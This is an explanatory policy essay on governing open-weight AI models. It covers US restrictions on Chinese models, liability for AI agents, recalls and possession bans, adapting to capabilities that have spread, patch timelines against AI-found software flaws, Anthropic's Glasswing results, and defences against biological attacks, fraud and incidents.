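In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 recommendations are not binding. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists among them banning these models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Part of the proposal would extend an existing order, made public in October, that bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

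The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid $5 billion to help replace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models are harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without revealing where they came from. This is a good argument for keeping records of which models a company uses. There is weaker evidence that Chinese models are especially dangerous to the businesses using them. Uren calls that part of the report "a bit handwavy", because hidden security problems could affect any AI system.

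The Trump administration was also considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage such use without banning it. The rule was only an idea, and a government website had itself used a model from Alibaba to search proposed regulations. Companies could comply only if they knew which models were in the products they had bought.

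Neither proposal would stop a private person from running Kimi K3 at home, even for fraud, because a private person has no federal contract to lose and no corporate website on which to disclose anything. The proposals are not designed to deal with misuse by individuals. Their main purpose is to reduce the number of American businesses that depend on Chinese developers, and they could do that.

### State laws that apply to agents

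In the United States, state law offers more to a victim like Ben. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, so Anna couldn't simply blame her agent. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the injury or couldn't have foreseen it, so Ben would have to prove as much as before.

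State contract law already covers purchases made by AI agents. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, written in 1999, under which a program can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Someone whose agent pays too much for a sofa may therefore have to honour the deal. The Act applies whether the agent uses a hosted model or a downloaded one, because it concerns what the agent did and who used it.

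### Recalls, possession bans and bans on harmful use

Governments that want to go further could order companies to recall a model, make it illegal to possess one, or punish people who use one to cause harm.

| Measure | Against providers and hosts | Against a person with a private copy | How authorities would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall order | Works quickly on hosted models and public downloads | Can't remove the copy | Fines and orders to a few companies |
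| Possession ban | Works on businesses within the country | Illegal to keep, but hard to find | Download records, informants and searches of devices |
| Ban on harmful use | Works if they knowingly help | Works if police can identify the person | Investigation after an attempt or actual harm |

A recall order is the easiest to enforce because it is addressed to a few identifiable companies with assets. In Anna's case, it would have worked fully only if she used a hosted product.

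A ban on possessing agents would apply to her in all three arrangements, but a ban on possessing particular weights would apply only in the last. To find private copies, police would have to search people's devices. If 10,000 people kept a banned model and police could search 200 homes a year, the searches would take 50 years. An owner could also alter the weights slightly, so the law would have to define how different an altered model must be from the banned one to be legal.

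Such a ban would still have a large effect, because most businesses, including hosts, and many individuals would obey it. But its targets would be the least likely to obey, and it would criminalize researchers and also defenders like Hugging Face's staff. A second article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

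Bans on harmful use avoid these problems. Fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes, whichever model the offender uses, and people who do no harm have nothing to fear from a search. But offenders are hard to catch. If police identify one in 100 and the penalty is $50,000, the expected penalty per offence is $500, which won't deter someone who expects to make $1,000. If they identify one in 20, the expected penalty is $2,500. More investigators and better records at banks and websites may therefore deter more crime than heavier sentences. They would help less against offenders in countries that don't cooperate, and very little if a single attack could kill thousands of people.

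Some laws punish conduct before it causes harm. Italy's new decree makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards from a high-risk AI system, or to alter such a system unlawfully, if this endangers life or public safety. Prosecutors still have to discover the alteration, though. It is easier to check whether a developer has met its duties before publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against banning open models but says their developers should reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, like developers of closed models.

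None of these criminal laws is much use against Anna, who meant no harm and didn't know what her agent had sent. Compulsory insurance for people who give agents broad powers would at least help Ben get paid. Companies could include the premium in the price of a hosted agent, but no seller can collect one from someone who downloads OpenClaw and a free model.

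## Preparing for capabilities that cannot be withdrawn

People can still reduce the harm a dangerous model does after its weights have spread, an approach researchers call adaptation. For example, an agent cannot exploit a software flaw on a machine whose owner has already repaired it. Adaptation works best before a capability is widespread, so the release lag is also the time available to prepare.

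### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how they spread. They describe a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Decisions about release affect development and spread. Adaptation affects the rest of the chain:

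- Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

In their example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The company can avoid some of these emails by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also keep some false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

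Avoidance, defence and remedy roughly match the three numbers in the marginal-risk formula. In the earlier invented example, 5,000 attempts with a 1.5% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success caused losses of $750,000. If avoidance cut the attempts to 4,000, defence cut the success rate to 1% and remedy cut the damage to $5,000, losses would fall by 73% to $200,000, even though no single measure cut its number by more than half. Real attackers might respond to a lower success rate by trying more often.

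Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and don't claim to know how well each would work. They also point out that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

### Toner's argument against non-proliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread instead of trying to prevent it indefinitely.

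Toner's argument depends on the difference between the most advanced models and any fixed level of capability. The most advanced models cost more to train each year, so few organisations can build them and a government can watch those few. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year, so a government would have to watch more and more people to keep it from everyone. She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect, because soil contains traces of uranium.

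Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Developers can lengthen it by holding a model back for a while, and better forecasts let defenders start preparing earlier. She supports such delays, so she disagrees with supporters of restriction less than her title suggests. She says many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two.

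Her argument covers people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem.

### Harms that outrun any defence

Adaptation fails if the harm arrives before the defence or is too great to remedy. Toner accepts that this could happen. The buffer may be too short, or the owners of power grids and hospitals may find it too hard to change their security. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer because attackers would already have the weights. Learning from decades of accidents, as people can with roads, would be unacceptable if each attack killed a million people.

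One reply is that indefinite restriction would also fail, and would take great effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the large number of chips that a model like Kimi K3 needs, but smaller models, which need fewer chips, keep catching up.

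Bernardi and colleagues also see adaptation as an addition to restrictions, not a replacement. This is probably the better reply, because it doesn't assume that defences will always be ready in time. If a defence takes five years to build and the lag is four months, an extra year's delay still leaves a gap of 44 months. But the delay also prevents a year of possible attacks, which matters a lot if one attack could kill thousands of people.

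### How much time a four-month lag leaves

Software is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw, and open-weight models can do the same four months later. If an organisation takes three months to install a patch (a repair for the flaw), the time left for everything else is:

4 months − 3 months = 1 month

In that month, somebody with access to the closed model has to find and report the flaw, and the software's developer has to write and test a patch. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, which would leave about two weeks to find and report it.

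| Time taken to install a patch | Time left with a 4-month lag | Time left with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 5 months | None (1 month too late) | 2 months |

Many organisations take more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) reports a survey, conducted for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, of 1,080 professionals at organisations in important sectors. Overall, 28% of organisations took more than three months, as did 45% of companies that manage IT services for others and 51% of small and medium-sized organisations. Only 8% of all organisations patched within a week.

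The slow IT companies matter most because they also expose their customers, even careful ones. ENISA's 2026 assessment repeats the 45% figure, but the figure comes from the earlier survey, so it doesn't show whether these companies have become faster or slower since.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the software before and after it is patched. This is much easier than finding the flaw from scratch, so they may not have to wait for an open-weight model that could find it unaided. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, says a patch gives an attacker a "complete blueprint" for an exploit, meaning code that attacks the flaw (TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*).

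Gitea is a program that organisations use to store and share code. Help Net Security reports that a working public exploit appeared the day after Gitea issued a patch for a critical flaw. In a campaign called Red Heron, attackers adapted the exploit, broke into Gitea servers and stole code and passwords. An organisation that took 90 days to install the patch would have been exposed to a public exploit for 89 days. The Stack reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attack on a different Gitea flaw 13 days after the public warning.

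Installing patches within a week would have cut the 89 days to 6 and avoided the slower attack. Quick installation therefore helps however long the release lag is, but a longer lag helps little once a patch has revealed the flaw. Philippou and colleagues cite data suggesting that about two thirds of the flaws attackers are known to exploit already have a patch.

Organisations often have reasons for being slow to install updates. Some run old systems that they can't take offline without stopping an essential service, and an automatic update can break a working system, as Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) points out. Testing an update on a few machines for a day would catch some of these failures without delaying it for months.

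### What early access for defenders has achieved

Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, so that defenders can repair software before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI has a similar programme for defenders called Daybreak. If open-weight models continue to trail by the usual 4 to 10 months or so, one comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between August 2026 and February 2027.

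Glasswing has worked best where one organisation can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the patch. Techzine reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users got the fixes without doing anything.

Results have been much worse for open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers. The May figures below come from the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November ones from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

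| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Projects patched 532 flaws in those 164 days. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws.

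Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted even fewer repairs, with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public register, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's 37,966 findings, but this percentage is too harsh because nobody has checked most of them. Of the 5,276 entries in the register that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn, 4% were marked as fixed. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic published too few details for outsiders to judge its results.

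Checking reports also takes maintainers time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed but minor. Anthropic claims 94.2% of its findings are real. One project's results can't disprove that, but Garrity also doubts the figure because it is unclear how Anthropic counted duplicates and withdrawn reports. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

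A backlog becomes more dangerous with time. According to Anthropic, researchers by convention publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. An organisation that takes 90 days to install a patch could therefore spend half that time exposed to a flaw whose details are public. For open-source software, paying people to check reports and write patches would probably help more than a model that finds more flaws. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

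Access has widened but is still uneven. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 40 organisations at first. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Open-source maintainers can now request a scan, and vetted security professionals can use Anthropic's other models with fewer restrictions. A small firm with its own ordering system and no security staff is unlikely to qualify for any of these options, although attackers could eventually use an open-weight model to search that system for flaws.

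### What households and small firms can do

Most households need to install the patches that result when models find software flaws, but they don't need such a model themselves. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance expects updates for his iPhone and every other piece of technology in his home. The simplest protection is to turn on automatic updates and replace devices that no longer receive them, including devices people rarely think of as computers. Help Net Security's *Week in review* reports that hackers have hijacked supermarket refrigeration controllers to send spam.

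People who host their own agent have more to update, because the harness, its skills and the computer it runs on may all contain flaws. If they can't patch something promptly, they can at least disconnect it from the internet. A backup that the agent can't reach helps them recover from both attacks and mistakes.

Small firms can avoid much of this work by paying for a hosted service. When Gitea had to fix another critical flaw in 2026, its cloud customers were due to get the update automatically, while organisations running Gitea on their own servers had to install it themselves, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-60004*. But outside providers aren't always quick, as the 45% figure shows. Before signing a contract, a firm should ask how many days the provider takes to install a critical patch, and preferably get a limit in writing.

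### Why biology and fraud are different

Defences against biological attacks take longer to build, which is why Amodei doubts that vaccines would arrive in time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. If open models lag closed ones by four months, an equally fast effort that began when a closed model first gained a dangerous capability would finish seven months after open models had it too. Vaccine developers would also need to know in advance which virus an attacker would choose.

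Preparations that work against many diseases avoid that last problem. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing antiviral drugs that work against a wide range of viruses. She calls her list a sketch, because she isn't an expert in biosecurity. Governments would have to begin most of these projects well before any particular model appeared.

Toner also suggests screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. This is a form of avoidance that can start much sooner than a vaccine programme. It has the same weakness as developers' restraint, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't check.

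*To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and flag phishing emails, card fraud and malicious DNA designs. They will probably work better for card fraud than for DNA designs, because banks see many fraudulent payments and can learn from them, while there are very few real cases of malicious DNA orders.

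Fraud has hardly any buffer left, because people can already download models that write convincing messages. But money is easier to replace than lives, and banks can delay a suspicious payment or sometimes reverse it. Suppose customers make 10,000 payments to new recipients and ten of them, of $5,000 each, go to fraudsters. If half of the victims realise their mistake within a day, a 24-hour hold would save $25,000 and delay 9,990 honest payments. That saves about $2.50 per honest payment delayed, which may justify holding a large transfer to a stranger but not an urgent payment to a plumber.

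A hold works only while the money is still at the bank. In November, thieves took an estimated $133 million from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa by sending it to other banks, and may then have converted it into cryptocurrency. Every further transfer gives the victim another institution to contact and less time to do it. If the money isn't recovered, the bank or an insurer can still repay the customer, which spreads the loss but leaves the thief with the money.

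### Finding out whether the preparations work

Governments and companies can't tell which defences work unless they learn about the attacks and accidents that still happen. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments set up incident reporting, with protection for whistleblowers, and suggest that non-profit organisations test these reporting systems. They warn that AI's part in an incident is often indirect, so reports may miss it.

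Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. Once a fix exists, the flaw appears in a public database if the manufacturer agrees. The database should help buyers compare products, but it won't show how long an IT provider took to install the fix. Manufacturers' reports also won't necessarily include whether an attacker used an agent, or which model it ran on.

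Reports help others only if they arrive in time. On ENISA's index, important organisations in the EU scored 26 out of 100 for sharing information with each other. According to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), ENISA also found that the EU still lacks a shared, complete and timely picture of events during a crisis. However, 17 member states now have a national policy for reporting software flaws responsibly, up from 7 in 2024.

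A useful report on a consumer agent would record which of the three arrangements the user had, what the agent was allowed to do, what went wrong and who noticed. It should include near misses, such as an address the agent almost sent. Meta could put a reporting button in Muse and attach the relevant log if the user agreed. OpenClaw's maintainers could offer something similar, but they would hear only from people who chose to use it, and probably never from someone using an agent to commit fraud.

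Reports of incidents can rise even when the harm is falling. If there are 1,000 incidents in one year and people report 10% of them, the authorities receive 100 reports. If better defences cut the incidents to 800 the next year, but a new website raises the reporting rate to 25%, they receive 200.

Regular surveys of randomly chosen households and firms would avoid this problem, provided the questions stayed the same. ENISA's 2022 survey grouped all organisations that took one to six months to patch, while the 2025 survey divided the answers at three months. The published results therefore can't show whether the share of organisations taking more than three months has risen or fallen.
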